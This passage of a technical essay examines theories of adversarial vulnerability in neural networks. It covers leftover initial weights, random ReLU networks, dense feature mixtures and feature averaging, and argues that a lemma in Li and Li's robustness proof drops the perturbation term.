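They then trained three-layer networks on two larger datasets, one of random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and the other of MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. They divided the first layer's starting weights by increasing factors and used PGD to measure how large a perturbation was needed to change the network's answer. Smaller starting weights made the networks harder to attack both along the unused directions and when PGD could move in any direction, but made almost no difference when the attack had to stay within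 the data's own subspace.

Only attacks within the subspace can use features of the data, so the experiment separates the vulnerability that comes from those features from the vulnerability that comes from the initial weights. Initialization affects the vulnerability to attacks outside the subspace but hardly affects the vulnerability to attacks within it. However, the projected MNIST images have no component in the unused directions, so the results don't show how much of the vulnerability of networks trained on ordinary images comes from the initial weights.

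### The same effect in the patch model

The patch model has an ℓ∞ limit, which makes the leftover weights much more dangerous. In the theory of Li and Li, each starting weight has variance 1/d. The average absolute value of a normal random number is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the absolute values of a neuron's d weights add up to about

d · 0.8/√d = 0.8√d.

With d = 10,000 and ε = 1, an attacker can shift every coordinate of a patch by 1 in the direction of the sign of a neuron's starting weight for that coordinate. This raises the neuron's input by about 80, while the scores that the network learns are only of order log d, which is about 9.

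This perturbation works without using any feature. With ten classes, the features occupy 20 of the 10,000 coordinates, and leaving those 20 unchanged lowers the shift of 80 in the chosen neuron's input by less than 0.2. The perturbation also shifts the input of every other neuron, but only by a random amount of around 1. With 50 neurons per class, these smaller shifts raise each class's score by about 20 per patch. If the attacker chose a neuron of the wrong class, that class gains about 100 from a single patch, while the correct class gains about 20 on top of its existing 9.

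A network can therefore learn only robust features and still be easy to fool. The robust network described earlier has weights of exactly γuᵢ, so it has no remainder. A network with the same feature coefficients that also kept its initial weights would misclassify the patch above.

Starting weights are the better target for an attacker under the ℓ∞ limit, but features are the better target under the ℓ2 limit. With an ℓ2 limit of 1, the starting weights of one neuron let an attacker raise its input by at most their length, which is about 1. If the neuron also has a non-robust coefficient B of 9, a step of 1 along v raises its input by 9.

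An ℓ∞ limit of 1 is also much looser in the patch model than the usual limits are for photographs. Changing each of 10,000 coordinates by 1 gives a perturbation of length 100, while a non-robust patch has a length of about 1.5 if β = 1. For CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74, while the image can have a length of up to 55.

If a neuron is connected to all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image and its starting weights have variance 1/3,072, a perturbation of 8/255 can shift its input by about 1.4. This is a large change, because the neuron's input from a clean image typically starts at 1 or less. A neuron that processes 3-by-3 colour patches has only 27 weights, and if their variance is 1/27, the same perturbation shifts its input by just 0.13. Small patches from thousands of photographs also vary in all 27 directions, so the first layer of a convolutional network should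 have no directions that training leaves untouched.

Li and Li's simulation is a weak test of this problem because it already includes the remedy of smaller starting weights, which are only a tenth as large as the theory assumes. At ε = 1.2, an attacker can use these weights to raise a neuron's input by about 1, compared with almost 10 if they had the theoretical size.

Perturbations along the starting weights should not transfer to a second network with independent starting weights, because there they shift a neuron's input by around 1 instead of 80. They are therefore bugs in Nakkiran's sense and can't explain why different networks share adversarial examples.

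### Neurons that adversarial training does not reach

Adversarial training can change the remainder R because the perturbed patches contain some of it. If only one neuron of a class responds to its patches, each training step removes a little of that neuron's starting weights, much as ℓ2 regularization does.

With several neurons, this process is incomplete. If two neurons of a class respond equally, the attack subtracts the sum of their weights, and the training step changes both neurons by the same amount. The sum of their remainders shrinks towards zero, but the difference stays the same. Remainders that start as R₁ and R₂ end up as (R₁ − R₂)/2 and (R₂ − R₁)/2. An attacker can still follow the signs of R₁ − R₂, which raises the first neuron's input by about 56 instead of 80 for d = 10,000. The second neuron's input falls by the same amount, but its output can't go below zero, so the two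 effects don't cancel.

A neuron that is inactive on every perturbed training patch gets no gradient, so its weights don't change. Its response to a clean patch might be −0.02. An attacker who adds the signs of its starting weights to a test patch raises the response to about 80 and activates the neuron.

A neuron is rarely completely inactive when there are many classes. On clean patches without noise, it is inactive only if its coefficients for all 2k features are negative, which has a probability of 1/4ᵏ at the start. In the simulation, which has two classes and 100 neurons per class, about 12 of the 200 neurons meet this condition. With ten classes, the probability is less than one in a million.

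But a neuron can keep its starting weights without being completely inactive. At the start, A and B are both negative for about a quarter of neurons. Such a neuron doesn't respond to the clean patches of its own class, so its starting weights don't enter any perturbation. As long as A and B stay negative and no clipping occurs, training can add other directions to the neuron but can't subtract its own remainder.

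A training attack that starts from a random point could remove more of the starting weights. If Li and Li's attack first moved every coordinate up or down by 1 at random, the input of an inactive neuron would shift by around 1 in either direction. Almost half of these random starts would switch on a neuron whose response was −0.02. An attack that also tries to raise the scores of wrong classes could then exploit the neuron, and training could correct it. PGD often starts from a random point, so adversarial training against PGD may remove much more of the starting weights than training against the attack in the theory.

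### Networks that have not been trained at all

Several theorems show that random networks have adversarial examples before any training. The simplest case is a linear function ⟨w, x⟩ with a random w of length 1. In 10,000 dimensions, w is almost perpendicular to any given x. If x has a length of 100, the inner product is typically around 1, so a step of about 1 along w or against it, which is 1% of the input's length, changes the sign. The same argument works for a ReLU network if its gradient hardly changes over such a short step.

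*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that random ReLU networks are vulnerable to small perturbations when each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed nonzero input x and almost any random weights, following the gradient over a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to a power of log d, flips the sign of the output, where d is the input dimension. The proof shows that enough neurons stay active along the path to keep the gradient from vanishing. Since x can be any nonzero input, the result doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. Another classifier might be perfectly robust on the same data, unlike in the geometric theorems, where every classifier is vulnerable.

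Later work removed the condition on the widths. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) reports that Bubeck and colleagues had already proved the result for general two-layer networks, and extends it to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. According to Melamed and colleagues, Montanari and Wu then further weakened the assumptions about width and activation function.

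Depth also matters, because Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network's output can be almost constant if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d. In that case, inputs have no adversarial examples nearby.

The formal conditions are far from those of real networks. For a single hidden layer, Bartlett and colleagues' proof assumes that the smallest width is at least (C · log of the largest width)²⁴⁰, where C is an unspecified constant. Even if C were 1, a network with equal widths would need more than 10⁷⁰⁰ neurons. The effect may still appear in networks of ordinary size. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers and 100 neurons per hidden layer to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST. They scaled each image vector to length 28 and found adversarial examples a few units away for most of the 1,000 test cases.

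Those networks were trained, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether their weakness came from initialization or from learned features. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the nearly linear behaviour of random networks. Melamed and colleagues partly fill this gap by proving that part of the weights stays random throughout training.

### Perturbations that give away their labels

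Random networks also make the relabelled datasets harder to interpret. Ilyas and colleagues found that a new network can learn from perturbations paired with their target labels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, studied perturbations without the images. They labelled each perturbation with the class of the training image it was made for, then tested whether a linear classifier could separate the classes.

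For an untrained two-layer network f with two classes, a linear classifier can provably separate the adversarial perturbations by class. As in the patch model, the gradient of f with respect to the input is a weighted sum of the responding neurons' weight vectors. About half of the neurons respond to any given input, so the gradient overlaps strongly with g, the same sum over all neurons, and the angle between them is typically about 45 degrees. The attack moves an input of class +1 against the gradient and an input of class −1 along it. With high probability, the perturbation's inner product with g is therefore negative for every class +1 input in the dataset and positive for every class −1 input.

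The vector g depends only on the random weights. The theorem places no condition on how the labels relate to the images, so it would hold even for random labels. The perturbations contain information about the label because the attacker used the label to compute them. A perturbation can therefore contain label information without containing any feature of the data.

A second theorem extends this to very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during training, and the same vector g still separates the perturbations. Experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were consistent with this. With a small learning rate of 0.001, a linear classifier fitted the perturbations almost perfectly from initialization to the end of training, and it also did well on perturbations made for test images. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights moved further and the fit was worse, but the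 perturbations were still easier to classify than the images themselves. The same held for PGD with up to 100 steps.

The theorem explains only part of why the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues works, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a proof of why it does. Zhang and colleagues tested their linear classifiers on other perturbations, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested their new networks on ordinary photographs. The random vector g does not help classify photographs, so accuracy on them still requires the attacked network to have learned something useful about the data.

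The theorem helps explain why the new network followed the perturbations in the permutation set, even though the visible content also predicted the labels. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test in which they aimed the attack on each image at the next class in the list. With the small learning rate, a linear classifier could again identify the target class from the perturbation alone. A network may learn such a simple pattern more easily than the shape of a dog.

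The classifier can even use the directions that training leaves unchanged. If the input dimension is much larger than the number of training images, it can separate the perturbed images by label using only directions orthogonal to all the training images. This result doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and only 3,072 input dimensions.

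## What the proof of robustness after adversarial training covers

According to Li and Li's main theorem on adversarial training, the trained network resists every perturbation within the limit ε, not only those used in training. One reason to doubt this is that part of the starting weights remains after training. Another is that the data that lead standard training to non-robust features also make a network that relies on robust features easy to attack.

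### The theorem and its premises

The theorem of Li and Li describes the network after a number of adversarial training steps that is polynomial in d, divided by η. For sufficiently large d, with high probability:

- The network classifies every training input correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε.
- Its error rate is o(1) on new inputs whose non-robust features have been set to zero.
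- Its robust error rate on new inputs is o(1), again counting every perturbation of size at most ε.

By then the largest A in each class is of order log d, and the largest B is close to zero. The data are the same as in the theorem on standard training. Robust features are stronger than the attack and non-robust features are weaker (α > ε > β). Non-robust features are also denser (Σβ³ > Σα³). The number of patches P and the sizes α, β and ε stay constant as d grows.

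### Writing another class's feature into every patch

The ℓ∞ limit applies separately to each coordinate of each patch. An attacker can therefore add ε·uⱼ, a weak copy of another class's robust feature, to all P patches and also subtract ε·u_y from the robust patches.

Take the ideal robust network, with weights γuᵢ and a large γ. After this attack, the true class scores γ·Σ(α − ε), summed over the robust patches, and class j scores γ·Pε. The network gives the right answer only if

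Σ(α − ε) > Pε.

Let n be the number of non-robust patches. The premises then imply the opposite:

Pε > nε = nε³/ε² > Σβ³/ε² > Σα³/ε² > Σα > Σ(α − ε).

The first step holds because there is at least one robust patch, and the third holds because β < ε. The fourth step is the density premise. The fifth holds because α > ε, so each α³/ε² is larger than α.

In the simulation, with one robust patch of size 2, 15 non-robust patches and ε = 1.2, the true class scores 0.8γ and the rival class scores 19.2γ. A stronger robust feature would not help, because the attacker can use every non-robust patch, and the density premise requires more than 1,000 of them for each robust patch if α is ten times ε.

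Keeping the scores small, in the curved part of the activation, doesn't help either. The comparison there is between Σ(α − ε)³ and Pε³, and the rival still wins because Pε³ > Σβ³ > Σα³. In the simulation, the two quantities are 0.5 and 27.6.

A trained network won't have exactly equal coefficients in every class. But for every class except the one with the largest total A, some other class has a total at least as large. Ignoring a small offset in the activation, the attack therefore works on at least (k − 1)/k of all inputs.

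The conflict is easy to miss because of the symbol ≫ ("much larger"). Li and Li write A ≫ B when the ratio A/B eventually exceeds any constant. If α ≫ ε and P is fixed, Σ(α − ε) exceeds Pε for large d. But Σα³ then exceeds Σβ³ as well, and standard training learns the robust features first. No fixed ratio α/ε avoids the conflict either. With one robust patch, the ideal robust network is safe only if α/ε is above P + 1, but the density premise requires it to be below the cube root of P − 1. In the simulation, these limits are 17 and about 2.5.

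### Which network withstands more

In the patch model, "robust" describes a feature within a single patch. But the network adds up its responses over all patches, so a feature that is weak in each patch can still be hard for a perturbation to overturn if it appears in many. The table gives the largest perturbation of the whole input that each of the two ideal networks withstands on the simulation's data, without noise.

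| Network | ℓ∞ limit | ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only non-robust features (weights γvᵢ) | 0.48 | 2.69 |
| Uses only robust features (weights γuᵢ) | 0.12 | 0.49 |

The network that uses non-robust features withstands perturbations at least four times as large under both limits. This reversal follows from the density premise, which makes the clean score from non-robust features at least (α/β)² times the score from robust ones. Li and Li say their results extend easily to other norms, but changing the norm doesn't remove the conflict, which also appears in the ℓ2 column.

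At the simulation's limit of 1.2, both networks fail, and so does any other classifier. Inputs of the two classes differ by at most 2 in any coordinate, apart from noise. An attacker can make two such inputs identical by moving each halfway towards the other, which changes each coordinate by at most 1. Any label a classifier then assigns is wrong for one of the two classes, so robust accuracy on these data can't exceed 50%.

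When α > 2ε, this argument no longer applies, and a robust classifier can exist. Li and Li point out that in their model, as in real image data, inputs of different classes lie much further apart than ε. That separation makes a robust classifier possible, but it is not enough to make a network robust if the network simply adds up its responses over all patches.

### The step that drops the perturbation

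The error enters the proof in Lemma D.28, which compares the scores of the true class and a rival class j under an arbitrary perturbation δ. For the true class, the proof allows for the loss of up to ε of the robust feature in each patch. For the rival, it starts with the response to the perturbed patch,

⟨wⱼᵣ, αu_y + δ⟩,

and in the next line replaces it with a constant times α·C, where C is the largest amount of u_y in any class-j neuron. That is a bound for the clean patch. C is only about 1/√d, so the proof concludes that the rival's score is o(log d).

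If δ = ε·uⱼ, the response also contains the term ε·A, where A is the neuron's own robust coefficient. In the trained network, A is of order log d, the same order as the score of the true class, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

Li and Li count this effect in two other proofs. The proof that standard training leaves a network vulnerable (Lemma D.14) relies on the rival's response to its own non-robust feature at strength ε. The proof that a robust network exists includes the term Pε in the rival's score, but then drops the factor P as a constant.

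Lemma D.28 also omits the overlap between δ and the weights left over from initialization. An attacker can use this overlap to raise a neuron's input by about 0.8ε√d, which grows much faster than log d. The proof would still need a bound on these weights even if the inequality for the features held.

The version that Li and Li published at ICLR in 2025 contains the same step, and the conference's page for the paper lists no correction. Lee and Chung (2026) cite the paper for its explanation of how adversarial training leads networks to learn robust features. The gap does not directly affect that explanation, because the growth of A and B depends only on the attack used in training.

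### What still holds

The theorem on standard training doesn't depend on Lemma D.28. Its proof gives an explicit attack and counts the rival's response correctly. But the theorem doesn't show that networks are vulnerable because they learn non-robust features, since a network that had learned only the robust features of these data would also be vulnerable.

The part of the proof that covers the two phases of adversarial training doesn't depend on the lemma either, but the cross term that can switch neurons off is still a problem there.

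If training reaches a large A and a small B, the network resists the one-step attack used in training. That attack mainly weakens the true class, and it leaves at least α − ε of the robust feature in each robust patch. The amount it adds for a rival class is of order d^(c − 1/2), up to powers of log d, where d^c is the attack's step size. This amount shrinks as d grows if c is below 1/2.

With larger steps, such as the simulation's step of 1,000, even this attack can add a rival class's feature to a patch. For example, if the weights of a strongly active true-class neuron include −0.01 times the rival's robust feature, subtracting 1,000 times those weights adds 10 times that feature to the patch, which clipping reduces to 1.2.

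### Why PGD may have missed the attack

In the simulation, Li and Li measured robust accuracy with PGD and saw it rise in the second phase. The shape of the activation may explain this rise, but nobody seems to have tested that conjecture. A clean patch contains none of the rival's robust feature, so the rival's neurons have inputs close to zero. The activation is flat at and below zero and almost flat just above it, so PGD, which follows gradients, gets little or no signal that adding uⱼ would eventually raise the rival's score.

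The simulated noise counts against this conjecture. It has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every coordinate, so about half of the patches contain a little of uⱼ by chance. A rival neuron with a large A responds to those patches, and its gradient points in the right direction. Standard PGD takes full-sized steps however small the gradient is, so it should find the attack in many of these patches. One such patch can be enough, since it adds 1.2 for the rival class, while only 0.8 is left for the true class. The conjecture is more plausible if the test attack used the gradient itself, as the training attack does, because a tiny gradient then produces a tiny step.

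Adding 1.2·uⱼ to all 16 patches by hand would test the trained network without gradients. Any robust accuracy above 50% measured with PGD is an overestimate, because no classifier can exceed that on these data.

### Possible repairs

One could limit how many patches the attacker may change. With one robust patch and s changed patches, the ideal robust network is safe if α > (s + 1)ε. The simulation does not meet this condition even for s = 1, because its α is 2 and the condition requires more than 2.4. For s = 3, the condition holds with α = 5, ε = 1.2 and β = 1, and 130 non-robust patches satisfy the density premise. After the attack, the true class then scores 3.8γ and the rival class 3.6γ.

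But this limit also protects the network that standard training finds. If an attacker can change only three of the 130 non-robust patches, the true class still has 127γ, against 3.6γ for the rival. The limit that makes the second theorem possible therefore stops the attack in the first from working.

A more selective restriction would let the attacker change only robust features in robust patches and only non-robust features in non-robust ones. The ideal robust network is then safe whenever α > 2ε, while the attack on the standard network still works. This rule also excludes perturbations along the starting weights. Li and Li restrict the training attack in a similar way in their paper on robust overfitting. But robustness then no longer means resistance to every ℓ∞ perturbation. For example, a real attacker can faintly draw a cat's ear on the background, which this restriction rules out.

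Thresholds would block the feature attack without restricting the attacker. Suppose a neuron responds to its feature only above a strength of ε. Weak copies of a rival class's feature then add nothing, however many patches contain them, while each true robust patch still adds α − 2ε, which is 0.6 when α = 3 and ε = 1.2.

Getting the network to learn such thresholds is difficult. If they are fixed at ε from the start, a neuron can't respond to non-robust features, because β is smaller than ε. Standard training would then no longer learn those features, and the model would no longer explain adversarial examples. If the thresholds are adjusted during training, raising them must reduce the training loss. But the attack in the theorem hardly ever adds rival features, and a higher threshold lowers the score of the true class. The theory would therefore need a stronger attack, probably with several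 steps.

Smaller starting weights would address the other omission in Lemma D.28. If their standard deviation is somewhat below 1/d instead of 1/√d, an attacker can no longer raise a neuron's input by an amount that grows with d. Li and Li allow the variance to be one over any polynomial in d in their proof sketch, but their formal assumptions set it to 1/d. Training would take longer with smaller weights, because the time before a coefficient starts growing quickly is inversely proportional to its starting value. For d = 10,000, reaching that point would take about 100 times as long. The proof would also need a tighter bound on the noise, because the current bound of about 1/√d would be far larger than the starting coefficients. Smaller starting weights would not help against an attack that uses features.

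The last option is to weaken the density premise. Li and Li state it for a general power τ, comparing Σβ^τ with Σα^τ, and assume that τ is at least 3. The conflict with robustness arises for every τ of 1 or more. With τ = 0, the premise only requires more non-robust patches than robust ones, and the ideal robust network can be safe. For example, with one robust patch of size 10, five non-robust patches of size 1 and ε = 1.2, the true class scores 8.8γ after the attack and the rival class scores 7.2γ.

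Standard training would then learn the robust feature first, since its sum of cubes is 1,000 and the non-robust feature's is 5. It would learn the non-robust feature first only if that feature's coefficient started about 200 times larger, or if the robust feature were missing from more than 99.5% of the inputs. In the second case, the robust feature could protect fewer than 0.5% of inputs.

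## Perturbations built from mixtures of features or training examples

In the patch model, the non-robust feature is a separate pattern in the data. Other proofs show that networks can be fragile even without such a pattern. In these proofs, gradient descent adds many features or training examples together in the same weight vector, and an attacker can change the output with a small perturbation in the direction of that sum.

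### A trace of every feature in every neuron

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li build each input as

x = z₁M₁ + z₂M₂ + … + z_dM_d + noise.

The features M₁ to M_d are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and there are as many of them as input dimensions. Only about s of the coefficients z are nonzero in any one input, where s is smaller than √d. Most of these are equally likely to be positive or negative and have a size of about 1/√s, so the input without noise has a length of about 1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coefficients, with weights of similar size. Such *sparse coding* models are a common way to describe images, text and speech.

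Suppose d = 1,000,000, s = 400, and the label is the sign of the sum of the feature coefficients. A typical input might contain 208 features with a coefficient of 0.05 and 192 with a coefficient of −0.05. The sum is 0.8, so the label is +1.

Without noise, a linear classifier that computes this sum is always right. But an attacker can bring the sum to zero by lowering all million coefficients slightly. A perturbation of length ε, spread evenly over the features, lowers the sum by 1,000ε, so a length of 0.0008 is enough. Thresholds make this much harder. For example, one neuron per feature could output zero while the coefficient is between −0.025 and 0.025, and otherwise output only the part beyond that range. The 999,600 absent features would then no longer affect the sum, and the attacker would need a length of 0.02.

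The network in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory has thresholds of this kind, which they raise manually early in training. They argue that this imitates real networks, whose neurons respond to fewer inputs as training goes on.

Early in standard training, a neuron whose initial weights happen to overlap slightly more with one feature than with the others grows fastest along that feature, until its weights consist mostly of it. Accuracy is still around 50% at this point. Then the loss starts to fall, and the neuron's weights also gain a small component of every other feature.

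The reason is in the gradient step, which adds to the neuron's weights the inputs it responds to, multiplied by their labels. A neuron for M₁ responds when z₁ is nonzero. All of these inputs contain M₁, but only a share s/d of them contain M₂. When M₂ is present, its sign agrees with the label slightly more often than not, just as the sign of M₁ does. The step therefore adds about s/d as much of M₂ as of M₁, and the same goes for the other features. Up to a scale factor, the weights become

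w ≈ M₁ + (s/d) · (M₂ + M₃ + … + M_d).

Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a *dense mixture*. They prove that it forms, with amounts that may differ from s/d by a small power of d. They look at the component of each gradient step along the weighted sum of all features. This component is an average of the label times the weighted sum of coefficients, multiplied by a positive factor from the loss. Because the label is the sign of that sum, the product is never negative, so the mixture builds up step by step.

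In the example, the neuron contains 0.0004 of each of the other features, which gives the mixture a length of 0.4. The mixture's overlap with the typical input is about 0.0003, far below the threshold of 0.025. But its overlap with a perturbation of length ε spread evenly over all features is 0.4ε. The perturbation shifts all 400 responding neurons in the same direction, for a total shift of 160ε.

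| Classifier | Score of the typical input | Length of the perturbation that brings it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Linear sum | 0.80 | 0.0008 |
| Thresholds, neurons with the dense mixture | 0.53 | 0.0033 |
| Thresholds, neurons without it | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The mixture raises the score of the clean input from 0.40 to 0.53, so removing it would not help standard training. The mixture still forms when the noise is much longer than the signal, even though a classifier that uses only the sum of all features then does little better than chance. A gradient step follows any direction that currently correlates with the label, even if the network could not classify with that direction alone. The mixture also forms when training starts from neurons that don't contain it.

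By Ilyas and colleagues' definitions, the sum of all features is itself a useful, non-robust feature. Unlike the non-robust feature in the patch model, this sum isn't a separate pattern in the data. It consists of the same features that a robust network would use one at a time.

### How adversarial training removes the mixture

The theorem on standard training holds from a certain training step up to a super-polynomial number of steps. In this range, the network's clean error is o(1), but its robust error is 1 − o(1) under ℓ2 perturbations of length s^−(0.5 + 10c), where c is a small constant. Neither more training examples nor a penalty on large weights prevents this. The attacker moves the input along the sum of all features, weighted as in the labeling function, with the opposite sign to the label. This direction depends on the data and not on the network's starting weights, so the same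 perturbation fools independently trained networks.

Adversarial training, which here starts from a network that has already had standard training, adds that direction to the training inputs with the wrong sign. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.01 along it changes the sum of the coefficients from 0.8 to −9.2. The gradient step on such an input shrinks the mixture instead of enlarging it. As the mixture shrinks, the attack shifts to the 400 features that are present, which are too strong for the attack to erase.

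Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training with a one-step attack lowers the robust error to o(1) against every ℓ2 perturbation of length up to s^−(0.5 + c), including those the training attack never produces. This training changes the weights by only a vanishing share of their squared length, which is why it is called "feature purification". Afterward, the thresholds keep faint copies of many features from adding up, which nothing in Li and Li's network does.

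The guaranteed improvement is small under the ℓ2 norm. The two radii differ by a factor of s^(9c), which is about 1.06 for s = 400 and c = 0.001. Under the ℓ∞ norm, for features that don't spread over many coordinates, the factor is close to s^0.25, or about 4.5.

A further theorem shows that classifiers that don't learn features aren't robust on the same kind of data, even without noise and at a much smaller perturbation radius than the trained network withstands. The robust error of a linear classifier, a polynomial of fixed degree or the network's neural tangent kernel is close to 50% or higher. A kernel fixed at the start of training therefore can't explain the robustness that adversarial training achieves on these data.

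In experiments with CIFAR-10 networks, Allen-Zhu and Li took one layer of a ResNet-34 at a time, froze the earlier layers at adversarially trained weights, reset the remaining layers, and gave those standard and then adversarial training. After the standard stage, robust accuracy was 0%, even though the earlier layers had robust weights. The adversarial stage changed most neurons only slightly. Their weight vectors before and after it had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.8 or more, while both were nearly unrelated to the starting weights. This fits the theory, but the stopping rule favours small changes. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the adversarial stage as soon as robust accuracy matched that of the original network, because longer training might have changed individual neurons too much.

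Starting adversarial training from standard weights doesn't seem to lower robust accuracy. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, robust accuracy reached 46.0% from standard weights and 45.7% from random ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried to rebuild perturbations from as few features of an adversarially trained network as possible. Perturbations made against standard networks needed more features than those made against adversarially trained networks, as one would expect of a dense mixture. The comparison somewhat favors the adversarially trained networks, though, because the features came from adversarial training in both cases.

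### Neurons that average the clusters of a class

Features can be mixed in much more than trace amounts. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs that form k clusters. The cluster centres μ₁ to μ_k are perpendicular vectors of length √d, and each input is a centre plus normally distributed noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. Some clusters belong to class +1 and the others to class −1. The network adds the outputs of one group of ReLU neurons and subtracts those of another.

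Frei and colleagues had worked with nearly the same data. According to Li and colleagues, Frei's group proved that a two-layer network trained for infinitely long reaches almost perfect clean accuracy but is vulnerable to perturbations with a length of order √(d/k), although another two-layer network withstands perturbations with a length of order √d. The proof relies on general conditions that the final weights must meet, and does not show what each neuron learns. Min and Vidal then conjectured that the neurons converge to averages of the cluster centres, and Li and colleagues proved this for a finite number of training steps.

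Roughly, the averages form as follows. Each gradient step adds to a class +1 neuron's weights the class +1 inputs it responds to and subtracts the class −1 inputs it responds to. Because the noise differs between inputs, the neuron initially responds to some inputs from every cluster. The updates soon outweigh the tiny starting weights, and the neuron then responds to every cluster of its own class and to none of the other class. A cluster with a smaller share in the weights keeps a higher loss and so receives larger steps, which evens out the shares. The weights of every class +1 neuron end up close to the same multiple of the sum of the class +1 centres, and likewise for class −1.

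Take k = 16 clusters, eight in each class, with d = 10,000, and leave out the noise. If P is the sum of the class +1 centres and Q the sum of the class −1 centres, the network computes

f(x) = max(0, ⟨P, x⟩/d) − max(0, ⟨Q, x⟩/d).

For an input at μ₁, in class +1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The attacker adds −c(P − Q), which subtracts c times each of the eight centres in the right class and adds c times each of the eight centres in the wrong one. The first term falls to 1 − 8c and the second rises to 8c, so they are equal at c = 1/16. P − Q has length √(16 · 10,000) = 400, so this perturbation has length 25. With k clusters, the same calculation gives c = 1/k and a length of √(kd)/k = √(d/k).

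A network with a separate neuron for each cluster can still be vulnerable if the neurons have no thresholds. The best attack removes one ninth of μ₁ and adds one ninth of each of the eight wrong centres, whose neurons' outputs add up. Thresholds of 1/2 block this attack because each neuron outputs zero until at least half of its centre is present. The attacker then has to replace half of μ₁ with half of a single wrong centre.

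| Network | Perturbation that reaches the decision boundary | With k clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of each class | 25 | √(d/k) |
| One neuron per cluster, no thresholds | 33 | √(d/(k/2 + 1)) |
| One neuron per cluster, thresholds of 1/2 | 71 | √(d/2) |

The last value is half the distance between two centres, and no classifier can withstand larger perturbations at both centres if they belong to opposite classes. The largest perturbation that the network found by gradient descent can withstand is therefore √(k/2) times smaller than the largest that the best possible network can withstand.

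The proof assumes that d is at least of order k¹⁰, which is about a trillion for k = 16. Averages also formed in a simulation with ten clusters and d = 3,072, so they seem to form at a much smaller d than the proof assumes.

### What finer labels change

Li and colleagues proved that when a network is trained by gradient descent to recognise all k clusters instead of the two classes, each neuron learns one cluster centre. Adding up the network's probabilities for the clusters in each class gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations with a length of order √d. The network has no thresholds, but its softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, has a similar effect, because small scores for many wrong clusters have little influence on the probabilities when one score is large.

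Finer labels alone don't guarantee this result. Li and colleagues constructed a network in which each cluster's neuron contains that cluster's centre plus the sum of all centres in its class. The network recognises the clusters almost perfectly and has a tiny loss, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) still makes it confuse the two classes. Gradient descent from small starting weights doesn't produce this network.

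Li and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layers, and trained the new layers with either two or ten labels. Each neuron's weights overlapped about equally with all five class averages of its group when trained with two labels, but mainly with one when trained with ten. The pre-trained layers presumably already separated the classes, so this supports the theory only for the last layers. But networks trained from scratch with ten labels were also more robust on the two-class task than networks trained with two labels, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

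The remedy can't help much in this form, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train with all ten labels and their robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limits is close to zero. If averaging causes that weakness too, the averaging must happen among features within a class, such as the parts of an animal. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which labels for object parts made recognition more robust.

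### When gradient descent does find robust weights

Min and Vidal also proved that training on clustered data can lead to a robust network if the activation is a power of the ReLU, according to Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*. Min and Vidal's proof is for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

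The example with 16 clusters shows why raising the ReLU to a power helps. With one neuron per cluster and a squared ReLU, an attacker who adds amounts c₁ to c₈ of the eight wrong-class centres gets a wrong-class output of c₁² + … + c₈². Spreading a perturbation of a given length over several centres doesn't make this sum larger. The network withstands perturbations of length 71 without thresholds.

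Smorodinsky and colleagues asked how long ordinary gradient descent takes to reach a robust solution. Their training set has just two points on a line, −1 with label −1 and 1 with label +1. The network computes

max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

The most robust decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point. Gradient flow converges to it once both points are correctly classified. Gradient descent also converges to it, but the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only as 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps.

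The logarithm comes from the loss. After a while, each neuron responds to only one of the points. Each step then adds the same amount to w₁ and b₁, so their difference stays fixed while their sum grows. The increments shrink exponentially as the sum grows, which makes the sum grow like ln(ηt), where η is the step size. The other neuron behaves in the same way. The boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

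The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows like ln(ηt). If the constant is 0.5 and the other starting terms cancel, the boundary is at about 0.07 when ηt is 1,000 and at 0.036 when ηt is a million. It reaches 0.01 when ηt is about 5 × 10²¹.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this prohibitively slow and expect larger networks to be no faster, because they can contain the same two neurons. In this example, however, the network has 93% of the best possible distance by the time ηt is 1,000, and only the last few percent take so long. The result matters more when the starting weights are badly unbalanced, because that makes the constant in the numerator larger. In simulations with common ways of choosing the starting weights, convergence was often even slower than the theory predicts.

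### Perturbations as sums of training examples

In the cluster model, the attack moves the input along a sum of cluster centres. If every training example is perpendicular to all the others, each one acts as its own cluster, so the attack moves the input along a sum of training examples. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, ICLR 2024) uses this to explain why a network can learn from perturbed images with wrong labels.

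They study a two-layer network with leaky ReLU activations, which multiply negative inputs by a constant γ between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. A theorem by Frei and colleagues shows that, after infinitely long training on nearly perpendicular examples xₙ with labels yₙ, the network classifies an input z by the sign of

Σ λₙ · yₙ · ⟨xₙ, z⟩,

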